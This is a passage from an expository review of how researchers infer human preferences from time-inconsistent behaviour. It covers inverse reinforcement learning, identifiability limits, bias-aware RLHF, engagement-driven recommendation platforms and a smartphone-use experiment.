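That conclusion depends on which explanations the observer considers. Alice might have wanted donuts and not known that the nearest shop was open. If this third explanation has the same prior as the others and also gives her path a probability of 0.10, the posteriors become 0.09, 0.45 and 0.45. She is now slightly more likely than not to prefer donuts.

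Evans and colleagues therefore jointly estimated a person's utilities, beliefs, discounting, noise and type (consistent, naive or sophisticated). Beth, for example, might also have taken her detour because she was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed.

### Donuts twice, the cafe once

Repeated choices give the program more evidence. In another example, the same simulated person makes three trips, eating donuts on two and taking Beth's long route to the cafe on the third. Evans and colleagues' program put the probability that she prefers the cafe at 0.59, plus or minus 0.05. The figure rose when they gave high levels of noise a lower prior probability. A program that ignored time inconsistency inferred that she prefers donuts and treated the cafe trip as an error.

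The detour explains why one visit can outweigh two. A sophisticated person who prefers the cafe has a reason to walk further to avoid the donut shop, but someone who prefers donuts does not. Still, a probability of 0.59 means odds of only about three to two in favor of the cafe, and it depends on the priors.

Evans and colleagues use "prefers" to mean that the cafe has the higher utility before discounting. This applies the long-run criterion to a hyperbolic discounter, and the program does not test whether that criterion is right.

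### What human judges can confirm

Evans and colleagues compared their program's conclusions with those of human judges in three experiments.

In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the person in the story knew which restaurants were open. They also saw two of her earlier trips, which suggested she liked the cafe. They then rated four explanations of either Alice's path or Beth's. The explanation they rated highest for Alice was that she gave in to temptation, and for Beth that she avoided it.

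In the second, 71 people saw one of the paths without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than time inconsistency. The program ranked the explanations similarly, because time inconsistency explains Alice's and Beth's paths only within a narrow range of utilities.

In the third, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% concluded that the person preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues compare this with the program's 0.59, but with so few judges, 54% is indistinguishable from an even split. The result still shows that many people don't simply count visits, since counting would have favored donuts.

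The experiments are reasonable evidence that the program captures how people explain one another's lapses. They can't show that those explanations are right, because nobody in the stories had real preferences to check. The restaurants' names may also have influenced the judges, who all know that people sometimes regret eating donuts. The judges might have had less reason to think of temptation if both restaurants had been unfamiliar.

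People's judgments of others can also be systematically wrong. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) draws on a 2017 experiment in which participants ranked 47 choices between sets of items, such as candies, by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. For candies, their rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumes people choose rationally apart from some noise. But in a separate dataset of choices between gambles, people's choices correlated at only 0.48 with the option that had the highest expected value.

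Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, produced candy rankings that correlated at 0.97 with the human rankings. A program can therefore agree almost perfectly with human judges by relying on the same mistaken assumption. Evans and colleagues themselves called for standards other than human judgment.

### When a known bias is informative

A bias can reveal more about a person than rational behavior would, provided the observer knows what the bias is. In the lunch example, if a time-consistent person who did not discount at all went to the cafe, her visit would show only that the meal was worth more to her than the donut's net value of 2. If the observer knows that Alice is naive and that k is 1, her path shows that the meal is worth between 7.2 and 11.7 to her, ignoring noise. If it were worth less, she would have gone to the nearest donut shop, and if it were worth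 more, she would have walked past the second one. Beth's detour narrows the range to between 9 and 11.7.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this idea with simulated people who had eight kinds of bias, including hyperbolic discounting. Given enough data, seven of the eight biases, at some strength, made behavior more informative about preferences than perfect rationality did. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much she valued speed, so her behavior revealed almost nothing about which of four reward functions she had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead tried to overtake if she cared enough about speed, so her behavior gave about half the information needed to identify her reward function.

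The advantage can disappear if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as rational apart from random noise, their estimates were sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behavior and kept their prior. They often did much better when they knew the type of bias but not its exact strength, or even when they assumed one kind of shortsightedness and people had another.

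Chan and colleagues used simulations because they could not know a real participant's true reward function. To check an estimate for a real person, they would have needed another way to find out what that person wanted, which would have relied on its own assumptions. Their results show how well a program can recover a reward function that the researchers chose, but don't address Infante and colleagues' objection that a real person may have no consistent ranking to recover.

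### Learning the bias from data

If assuming the wrong bias is so harmful, a program might do better to learn the bias from behavior. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A program that attributed everything to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

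Learning the bias requires assumptions, because any behavior is compatible with any reward function if the bias can take any form. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove a related limit for people who discount non-exponentially. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the program knows what she wants in some of those tasks, or that her planning is close to optimal.

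They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people planned routes through small grids, then used it to infer the rewards those people were pursuing. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a planner could obtain using the inferred rewards. The last column replaces the neural network with exact calculations that assume the person plans optimally.

| Simulated person | Network assumes optimal choice | Network assumes random noise | Network learns bias, some rewards known | Network learns bias, no rewards known | Exact calculation assumes optimal choice |
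|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Sophisticated | 87.5% | 77.1% | 91.8% | 87.9% | 96.7% |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Sophisticated, with noise | 51.5% | 74.5% | 98.8% | 77.0% | 48.0% |

When people were both time inconsistent and noisy, learning the bias worked extremely well if the program knew some of the rewards. Otherwise, it did about as well as assuming random noise. The neural network was also imprecise. For people who planned optimally, it obtained about 86% to 87% of the possible reward, while exact calculations obtained 98%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, although better networks could change that.

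A real person's rewards are harder to know in advance, even in part. An analyst could start with uncontroversial cases, such as choosing the cheaper of two otherwise identical energy tariffs, and measure the person's mistakes there. But a bias measured in one setting may not carry over to another. For example, measuring someone's present bias over money might not reveal her bias over exercise.

### Language models and other recent methods

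*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) presents a way to estimate a person's discount function from their decisions. Designers of systems that nudge people toward a goal still commonly model those people as exponential discounters because the mathematics is easier. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) examines when that simplification affects the help a system gives.

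Evans and colleagues had to specify the possible explanations by hand. Language models have made it easier to consider many at once. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses GPT-4o to propose 20 hypotheses about a person's tastes and estimate how likely each action is under each of them, then updates the probabilities of the hypotheses with Bayes' rule. In the paper's test, someone walks toward a Japanese restaurant, discovers that it is closed, and turns back to eat Chinese food. The combined method assigned a 48.4% probability to the correct ranking of Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican food. GPT-4o alone assigned it 1.2%, less than the 5% it would have had if all 20 hypotheses were equally likely.

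The person in that story is consistent, so the test does not show whether the method can recognize a lapse. In another version, the Japanese restaurant is open and the person still turns back. Gelpí and colleagues thought the three best-fitting hypotheses were random choice, a choice that depended on plans after lunch, and convenience, none of which was time inconsistency. *AutoToM* (2025) goes further by having the program build and adjust its own model of the person, but still assumes she acts rationally given her beliefs and goals. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a language model may introduce the same assumption when it estimates how people would act, though newer models may differ from the ones they tested.

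Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, also estimate preferences and flaws in decision-making together, but in language models. They instructed the models to adopt 24 sets of priorities, such as caring about the environment, and had them play three games in which private and shared interests conflict. They used the moves to estimate each model's priorities, how much it discounted later rounds, how often it planned only one step ahead, and how often it lapsed.

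The estimated priorities broadly matched the instructions, and estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others. Preferences measured with standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not predict play consistently. The researchers could compare their estimates with the instructions, while Evans and colleagues had nothing comparable. But a language model may follow its instructions imperfectly, so a mismatch could come from either a wrong estimate or the model's behavior. The study also uses exponential discounting, so it does not test whether the method can detect a reversal like Alice's.

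Someone's behavior may also change because she is still finding out what she likes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people whose choices improve with experience. They point out that earlier methods, including that of Evans and colleagues, assume a fixed way of choosing. If a person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks toward zero, an observer can do well at identifying her best option by assuming it is whatever she did last. In general, the observer cannot learn how much better that option is than the alternatives. The rule is not guaranteed to work for a smoker who wants to quit but lapses every evening, and it would identify smoking as her best option.

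Other researchers try to limit the influence of biased choices. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and the standard method treats every choice as equally reliable. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) had a language model estimate how likely each choice was to reflect a cognitive bias, then gave suspect choices less weight. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On questions covering 29 biases, a model trained with the adjusted weights gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 2% after training on the same choices with equal weights.

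The method is useful when a biased choice reveals little, but it discards information that an accurate model of the bias could use. In Alice's case, it would give little weight to her stop at the donut shop, the only evidence that the cafe meal is worth less than 11.7 to her. The method also depends on recognizing the bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the language model detected most reliably, and by at most one point for the four it could barely detect.

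Horter and colleagues asked questions that had correct answers, but people disagree about which choice is correct for the smoker. Anyone who instructs a language model to mark her evening cigarette as biased has already sided with her morning self. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-established experiments show that people choose less rationally, but experiments on present bias do not settle which choice is less rational.

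## What behavior alone cannot identify

An hour at the gym requires 10 units of effort from Carol and Dana now and benefits them later. Carol's later benefit is 18, but she gives it half weight when deciding (β = 0.5). Dana's is 9, and she gives it full weight (β = 1). Both therefore value the benefit at 9 and stay at home. If a closer gym cut the effort to 8, both would go. An observer who varied the effort for years and recorded every visit would find no difference between them. Yet if the later benefit is counted in full, going when the effort is 10 would leave Carol 8 units better off and Dana 1 unit worse off.

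Carol may be sophisticated or naive about her bias, so the observer has three people to tell apart.

| | Carol, sophisticated | Carol, naive | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice on the day | Stays home | Stays home | Stays home |
| Effort below which she goes | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Extra later reward needed to make her go | More than 2 | More than 2 | More than 1 |
| Choice if asked in advance | Exercise | Exercise | Stay home |
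| Forecast of what she will do | Stay home | Exercise | Stay home |
| Most she would pay in advance to be made to go | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The advance choice separates both versions of Carol from Dana, and the forecast separates naive Carol from the other two, so an observer with both answers can tell all three apart. Demand for commitment is less useful because naive Carol, like Dana, would pay nothing for it, even though she has as much to gain from going as sophisticated Carol. A later reward also separates Carol from Dana, but only if the observer knows that both value the reward equally. Otherwise, Carol's weaker response might mean that she cares less about it.

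A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would be enough to determine its value. Visits and changes in effort do not identify how much Carol benefits from exercise, however many the observer records.

### When the observer knows the bias

Behavior can fail to identify a person's preferences even when she has no bias. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an extreme example, in which an analyst sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. In the standard model of noisy choice, this reward function reproduces her behavior perfectly, but it only restates what she does.

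Skalse and Abate use another gym example to illustrate the problem for people who discount non-exponentially. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and enjoying the results one step after that has a reward of 30. The person weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). At either of the first two steps, she can go home instead, for a reward of 0.

| Plan | Value before buying | Value after buying |
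|---|---|---|
| Go home without buying | 0 | |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Buy, then exercise | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |

Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways of acting on these preferences. A resolute person sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, so she buys the membership and exercises. A naive person buys it but doesn't exercise. A sophisticated person foresees that she wouldn't exercise, so she doesn't buy it.

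Skalse and Abate describe what an observer can learn by asking when two reward functions would produce the same behavior. Behavior "determines the reward up to" a set of transformations if two reward functions produce the same behavior exactly when one of those transformations turns one function into the other. Similarly, a bathroom scale with an unknown zero point determines people's weights up to adding a constant. It shows that one person is 5 kilos heavier than another, but not what either weighs.

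For naive and sophisticated people, the transformations are versions of what computer scientists call potential shaping. They change the value of every action available in a situation by the same amount, so the person's comparisons between those actions don't change. But which transformations have this effect depends on how she discounts, and the same ones could change which action is best for someone with a different discount function.

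Suppose the observer in the gym problem sees a naive person buy a membership and go home. The table compares the original rewards with an invented alternative in which she enjoys having a membership but gets nothing from exercise.

| | Original rewards | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Buying, exercising, later benefit | −1, −16, 30 | 1, −1, 0 |
| Value of buying, as she sees it at the start | 1 | 1 |
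| Value of exercising, as she sees it after buying | −1 | −1 |
| Undiscounted total if she buys and exercises | 13 | 0 |
| Undiscounted total if she buys and goes home | −1 | 1 |

Her behavior would be identical in both cases, including how often she made random errors. By the long-run criterion, she should exercise in the first case and go home in the second. The observer can't tell which case is true, even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of how she discounts. The same problem arises with a sophisticated person who never buys a membership. She may be avoiding wasting money on a gym that would do her a great deal of good if she went, or the gym may have nothing to offer her.

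Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is almost universal. In any environment where a person's actions affect her chances of reaching some later situation in which the episode is not yet over, every reward function has a rival that would produce the same behavior but a different best policy under exponential discounting. This holds whenever the person and the exponential discounter give the next step different weights relative to now. In the β-δ model those weights are βδ and δ, so the result covers anyone with β below 1. Even if two discount functions give the next step the same weight, a difference at any longer delay that can occur causes the problem in some environments.

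These theorems assume that the observer knows exactly how likely the person is to take each action and how actions lead to outcomes. They also assume every episode ends within a fixed number of steps and the observer sees the person in a single environment. Knowing the exact probabilities and outcomes makes the observer's task easier than it would be in practice, but the restriction to one environment makes it harder. In a second environment, for example, someone could offer the gym member the later benefit without the exercise, and her response would show whether she valued it. The theorems also don't show that the rival reward function in the table is plausible. Anyone who knows that exercise improves health can dismiss it, but that knowledge doesn't come from watching the gym member.

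### When the bias is unknown too

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who doesn't know how a person makes decisions. They divide the person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behavior and contains all her biases. Any reward function is compatible with any behavior, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that behavior anyway. Watching her in more environments wouldn't help, because they already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation.

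An observer might respond by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the behavior, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behavior alone. But three useless explanations come very close to that minimum. For a smoker who gives her packet away in the morning and smokes in the evening, they are:

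- She has no preferences and simply acts this way.
- At each moment, she wants exactly what she does.
- At each moment, she wants the opposite of what she does and always picks the worst option.

Each of these explanations adds only a line or two to a program that already describes her behavior. A sensible explanation, such as one in which she wants to quit but cravings distort her choices, must also specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full explanation would have to include that difference.

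A sensible explanation of behavior, written as a program, also has a reversed version of almost the same length, because the two differ by little more than two minus signs. If "she wants to quit and often fails" fits a smoker's behavior, so does "she wants to smoke, and her planning is wrong in exactly the opposite way".

The mirror-image result is the stronger part of the argument because Armstrong and Mindermann prove it for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than useless ones, mainly because human judgments of rationality are complicated and variable. But even if a sensible explanation were very short, simplicity would give no reason to prefer it to its opposite.

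Information about how a person reasons could help identify what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who stays in against a confident opponent. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that his hand is better. These goals are exact opposites in this game but lead to the same play. An observer could tell which goal she had from her reasoning if the observer knew what each step meant. For a human player, that would require knowing what the processes in her brain represent.

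People routinely infer one another's goals and often agree about what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. For example, we assume that nobody consistently does the opposite of what she wants. With assumptions like these, we can still infer goals from behavior, but the behavior can't confirm the assumptions. Evans and colleagues' program also relies on such assumptions, since it is limited to a few kinds of planner.

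### What a missed deadline reveals

Economists usually avoid the most extreme alternatives by assuming that people follow the β-δ model, which leaves only a few numbers to estimate. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) shows that behavior can fail to identify even those numbers. In its setup, a person has to complete a task by a deadline and finds it more convenient on some days than others. The analyst knows the exact probability that the person will complete the task on each day, given that it isn't already done.

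In one of their examples, two people have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One is time consistent. The other is present biased, with a β of 0.8, and knows it, and the trouble of paying varies from day to day somewhat differently for her. Their chances of paying on any given day differ by less than half a percentage point. Each has a just over 73% chance of paying on the last day if they haven't paid before then. A last-minute rush is therefore poor evidence of present bias, since a time-consistent person may also be waiting for a convenient day.

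Heidhues and Strack prove that any pattern in which the chance of completing the task never falls as the deadline approaches is compatible with every β and δ, for both sophisticated and fully naive people. In practice, economists get an estimate by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of costs and benefits. To show how much the assumed shape matters, Heidhues and Strack simulated a time-consistent person with five days to complete a task. The analyst knew δ and the correct mean and variance of the distribution but had to guess its shape.

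| Assumed shape | Estimated β if naive | Estimated β if sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Some wrong shapes fit so closely that an analyst with a realistic amount of data would probably not notice the mistake.

Adding more deadlines doesn't seem to make present bias much easier to identify. In *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023) simulated a fine that increased after 20, 40 and 60 days. A present-biased person with a β of 0.8 behaved almost exactly like a consistent person when the researchers reduced the range of her possible effort costs by about a quarter. People may also pay late because they forget. Forgetting can produce some patterns that the other explanations can't, but the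 researchers suspect that real data would rarely be good enough to identify it.

Another approach is to look for circumstances that change later payoffs without affecting present ones. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, find that such circumstances usually identify the discount factors of sophisticated people, but that precise estimates are hard to get because this kind of variation poorly captures preference reversals, the defining feature of present bias.

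### When the assumed bias is wrong

An observer who has to assume a value for β may assume the wrong one. Suppose the observer knows that exercise costs Carol 10 and that she goes only if the cost falls below 9. The observer estimates her later benefit as 9 divided by the assumed β. With the correct β of 0.5, the estimate is 18. With a β of 0.6, it is 15, which is too low but still leads to the right advice. If the assumed β is above 0.9, the estimate falls below 10 and the observer wrongly advises her to stay at home. With Dana, an observer could make the opposite mistake. Assuming a β of 0.6 for her would lead the observer to advise going to the gym even though the cost exceeds her benefit.

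Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show which mistakes the standard models can tolerate. A model that assumes people always choose the best action tolerates none. The usual model of noisy choice still finds the best policy if people make errors of a different kind than it assumes, as long as the best action is always the one they take most often. That condition fails for a smoker who would be better off abstaining but lapses on most evenings. If the observer wants to rank all policies correctly, the noisy-choice model tolerates only a mistake about the amount of noise. None of the standard models is guaranteed to find the best policy if the observer is wrong about the discount rate or about how actions lead to outcomes.

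This standard is demanding because the inferred reward function must have exactly the same best policies as the true one. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount rate to give similar results. It does in Carol's case, where a β of 0.51 gives an estimated benefit of 17.6 instead of 18. But the error stays small only because the observer knows the cost of exercise to her. If the observer knew only that she weighs the benefit at 1 less than the cost, a cost of 501 and a benefit of 1,000 would fit equally well. With those values, an error of 0.01 in β would change the weighed benefit by 10, enough to reverse the prediction that she stays at home.

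Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They first prove that when actions can vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can, in the worst case, produce an error in the inferred reward more than half the largest possible size. But they construct this case by changing the person's behavior at exactly the actions the observer recorded, which is unlikely to happen naturally.

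Hong and colleagues show that the average error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. This result assumes, roughly, that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further does not make the action attractive again. They describe a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition, but argue that many natural biases satisfy it.

They also tested the idea with ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A program then estimated the pad's position from the behavior of a simulated pilot that imitated the players. Its estimates improved as its model of the pilot improved, and small errors in the model never led to large errors in the estimates.

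This is good evidence that better models of people are worth building, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann. Hong and colleagues assume that the data are enough to identify one reward function. The researchers also knew where the pad was, but nobody has a comparable record of what a smoker really wants. And they simulated short-sighted people by lowering an exponential discount factor, so the simulated people never reversed a plan.

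More realistic models can also make identification harder. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) allows people's foresight to vary with their situation. This might describe a smoker who plans well in the morning and badly at night, but it also gives an observer more ways to explain the same behavior.

### What other evidence adds

Observers can usually see more than one kind of behavior or setting. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments can identify her rewards, except for a constant added to all of them. This requires assuming that her goals and her way of making decisions are the same in both. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) finds that testing for inconsistency is very difficult using only a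 person's choices along a single path, but manageable with several observations.

An observer can answer some questions without identifying the rewards. Anyone who has seen how Carol and Dana respond to changes in effort can predict how often they would visit a closer gym, but could not tell from the same data whether the extra visits made either of them better off.

To help identify why someone misses a deadline, Heidhues and Strack suggest asking her each day how much she would pay to be able to continue with the task later. That amount should drop quickly as the days run out if she is waiting for a convenient day, and more slowly if she is putting off the effort because of present bias. In their five-day example, an analyst who knew δ and had these prices could still only place β between 0.82 and 1.28. With twenty days of prices, the estimate became precise, but only if the analyst knew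 δ. The method also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to her every day.

Forecasts are the most direct evidence of β̃, provided that people answer honestly and that present bias, not projection bias, explains their mistakes.

Advance choices separate Carol from Dana only if nothing relevant changes before the day. Strack and Taubinsky prove that, even for people with fairly simple preferences, changes of mind rule out time consistency only if the later ranking of two options always reverses the earlier one. Carol could sign up for the gym in advance, stay at home on 95 days out of 100 and still be consistent, because the other five visits might be valuable enough to justify signing up. Prices could rule out this explanation, as in the snack example. Similarly, paying for commitment proves that a person is time inconsistent only if temptation costs can't explain the payment.

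An observer can also ask people which of their choices they endorse. This is the only one of these methods that addresses reflective preferences directly, but the observer has to assume that the answers are stable and deserve authority. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their values can depend on the order of the questions. In another experiment they describe, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other one. Americans and Indians also tend to explain the same behavior differently. The observer also has to decide when to ask, since a smoker may answer differently in the morning than at night.

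## Platforms that learn from impulsive use

Social media platforms have records of what billions of people do, but almost all of those records come from people who are already scrolling. They therefore give little evidence of what the same people want when they are not being tempted.

Most platforms choose what to show by predicting engagement, meaning behavior such as clicks, replies and viewing time. In April 2023, for example, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would spend at least two minutes on a post (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

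People make these choices when the next item is in front of them and the downsides of continuing, such as lost sleep, come later. Present bias can therefore keep someone watching videos that she would have decided in advance to skip. A platform that maximizes viewing time will show her more like them. It learns which videos are hard to stop watching, and these may not be the ones she is glad to have watched.

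Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the chips. The guest may want more, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl. A host who cares only about the guest's happiness could still make the wrong choice, so a platform could make the same mistake even if it had no advertising to sell.

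### A session with two decision-makers

Kleinberg and colleagues adapt the dual-self approach to a stream of posts or videos. A reflective system decides whether to start a session. After each item, an impulsive system may carry the user straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective system decides whether to leave. The model has four parameters:

- Value (v̄) is the average benefit of an item while the reflective system is still interested.
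- The outside option (W) is what the time spent on one item would be worth elsewhere.
- Span (q) is the probability, after each item, that the reflective system still wants more.
- Moreishness (p) is the probability that an item makes the impulsive system continue automatically.

A session has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective system has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v̄ − W. In the second phase, the user stays only because the impulsive system keeps going. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each item costs her W. Adding the phases together gives:

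Average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Average welfare = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second figure would be negative, the reflective system never starts the session. Suppose v̄ = 2, W = 1, and the platform tries different content.

| Content | q | p | Items she wants | Items she views | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
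| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 0 (14 if she visited) | 0 (−4 if she visited) |

The second and third versions both lengthen the average session from six items to nine, so a platform that measured only session length would rate them equally, even though one nearly doubles her welfare and the other removes most of it.

If the platform kept raising p, her sessions would grow to ten items, and then she would abruptly stop visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest sessions gives the user no net benefit. They suggest this could explain why some of the heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

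Moreish content isn't always worse. If raising p from 0 to 0.5 also raised the value of each item from 2 to 2.5, her welfare would rise from 5 to 6.5. Longer sessions can also leave her worse off without temptation. Suppose two tutorial videos worth 3 each teach her what she needs, for a net benefit of 4. If the platform replaces them with ten videos worth 1.2 each, she watches five times as many videos and her net benefit falls to 2.

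In all of these examples, welfare means the reflective system's welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that this system's preferences are the user's real ones. Their model shows what follows from that assumption but gives no new reason to accept it.

### Telling better content from content that is harder to stop

A platform can tell apart the two changes that lengthened sessions to nine items by counting visitors. Suppose some users have better things to do, so W is 1.5 for them. They visit the original version, which is worth 1 to them, and the more interesting version, which is worth 2.5. They avoid the version that is harder to stop, because a visit would leave them 3.5 worse off. Longer sessions with fewer visitors are therefore a warning sign.

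This test works only if people foresee how long they will stay. A naive user who expected to stop after five items would keep visiting even when p was 0.9, and would lose 4 units each time. The platform would have long sessions and steady traffic, with no sign of a problem in either.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several other checks:

- Ask people how long they want to spend on the platform and compare their answers with how long they stay.
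- Ask how satisfied they were after each session. Among long sessions, satisfaction should rise with length if q is greater than p and fall if p is greater than q.
- Insert a suggested break. If many people leave when it appears, the impulsive system was probably keeping them there.
- Turn on autoplay. If people then watch far more celebrity gossip but only slightly more science, the gossip is probably more moreish.

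The amount of unwanted time is useful as a measurement but a poor target, because a platform that nobody visits wastes nobody's time.

### Users who try to steer the algorithm

A user can also try to change what a platform recommends by ignoring some of its recommendations. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead she must look for this to be worthwhile. In the model, her reflective system decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and her impulsive system decides for how long. The algorithm uses her responses to estimate what kind of user she is, then recommends whatever should produce the most engagement.

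In one of Shirali's examples, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she listens for 20 minutes when the service suggests the singer and for 10 when it suggests calm music. The singer remains the better choice for the algorithm unless the listener turns those suggestions down more than half the time.

She loses some enjoyment by turning them down, because she likes the singer too. If calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8, one refusal loses her 8. If that is enough to change the recommendations, she gains 2 on each later occasion and breaks even after four. Shirali's formula for the horizon she needs, 10/(10 − 8), gives five recommendations, including the one she refuses. Someone who looks less far ahead will accept the singer every time, and the algorithm will keep suggesting the singer. If the singer were worth 9.5,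 she would need a horizon of 20, although she would then lose little by accepting the singer.

Other users affect how hard this is. If enough of them share her taste, the algorithm can predict that they would refuse the alternative, so it will suggest calm music from the start. If most listeners want the singer, she has to reveal that she is different.

A button for expressing disinterest reduces the burden, even if it takes some effort to use. Suppose she loses 1 unit by pressing it. She can then show what she wants while still listening to the singer almost half the time, so she gives up about 5 units in the first step instead of 8. The horizon she needs falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. This assumes that the algorithm responds to the button and that she knows how much she will value each kind of music. Shirali's results are theoretical, and real users who can't tell whether their refusals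 matter have less reason to make them.

### A phone experiment with limits and bonuses

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied how much of their phone use people would rather avoid. They ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults from March to July 2020, recruiting Android users through advertisements that didn't mention phone use or social media. Participants installed an app called Phone Dashboard, which recorded their screen time, and completed four surveys three weeks apart. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day at the start.

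The researchers independently randomized two treatments. A quarter of participants learned three weeks in advance that they would earn $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over a three-week period, up to $150. Sixty percent of participants could use Phone Dashboard to set a daily limit on any app, starting the next day. When they reached a limit, some could get more time immediately or after a delay of up to 20 minutes, while others had to wait until the following day.

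The bonus continued to affect behavior after the payments ended.

| Period | Effect of the bonus on daily use |
|---|---|
| Three weeks before it began | −5 minutes |
| Three weeks while it applied | −56 minutes |
| First three weeks afterwards | −19 minutes |
| Next three weeks | −12 minutes |

Allcott and colleagues interpret the lasting effect as evidence of habit: using the apps less for a while makes people want them less later. Participants predicted this pattern well. Yet they hardly cut back in the weeks before the bonus, although doing so would have made it easier to earn. The researchers estimate that this early reduction was only 12% of what it would have been if participants had fully accounted for the habit. They seem to have known about the habit but ignored it when deciding whether to pick up the phone. This is a different kind of projection bias from that of Read and van Leeuwen's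 office workers, whose forecasts were wrong.

The limits reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. About 12 of those minutes went to other apps on the same phone. Setting a limit was optional, but in the final weeks 78% of participants with access to the feature still had limits that would have restricted their earlier level of use. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

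This is better evidence of endorsement than most of the commitment contracts described earlier. Participants lived with the limits for weeks, and only about 4% used the option to opt out permanently. Those who set tighter limits also tended to value the feature more and to report a stronger wish to use their phones less. In Carrera and colleagues' gym study, by contrast, wanting to change hardly predicted who accepted a contract.

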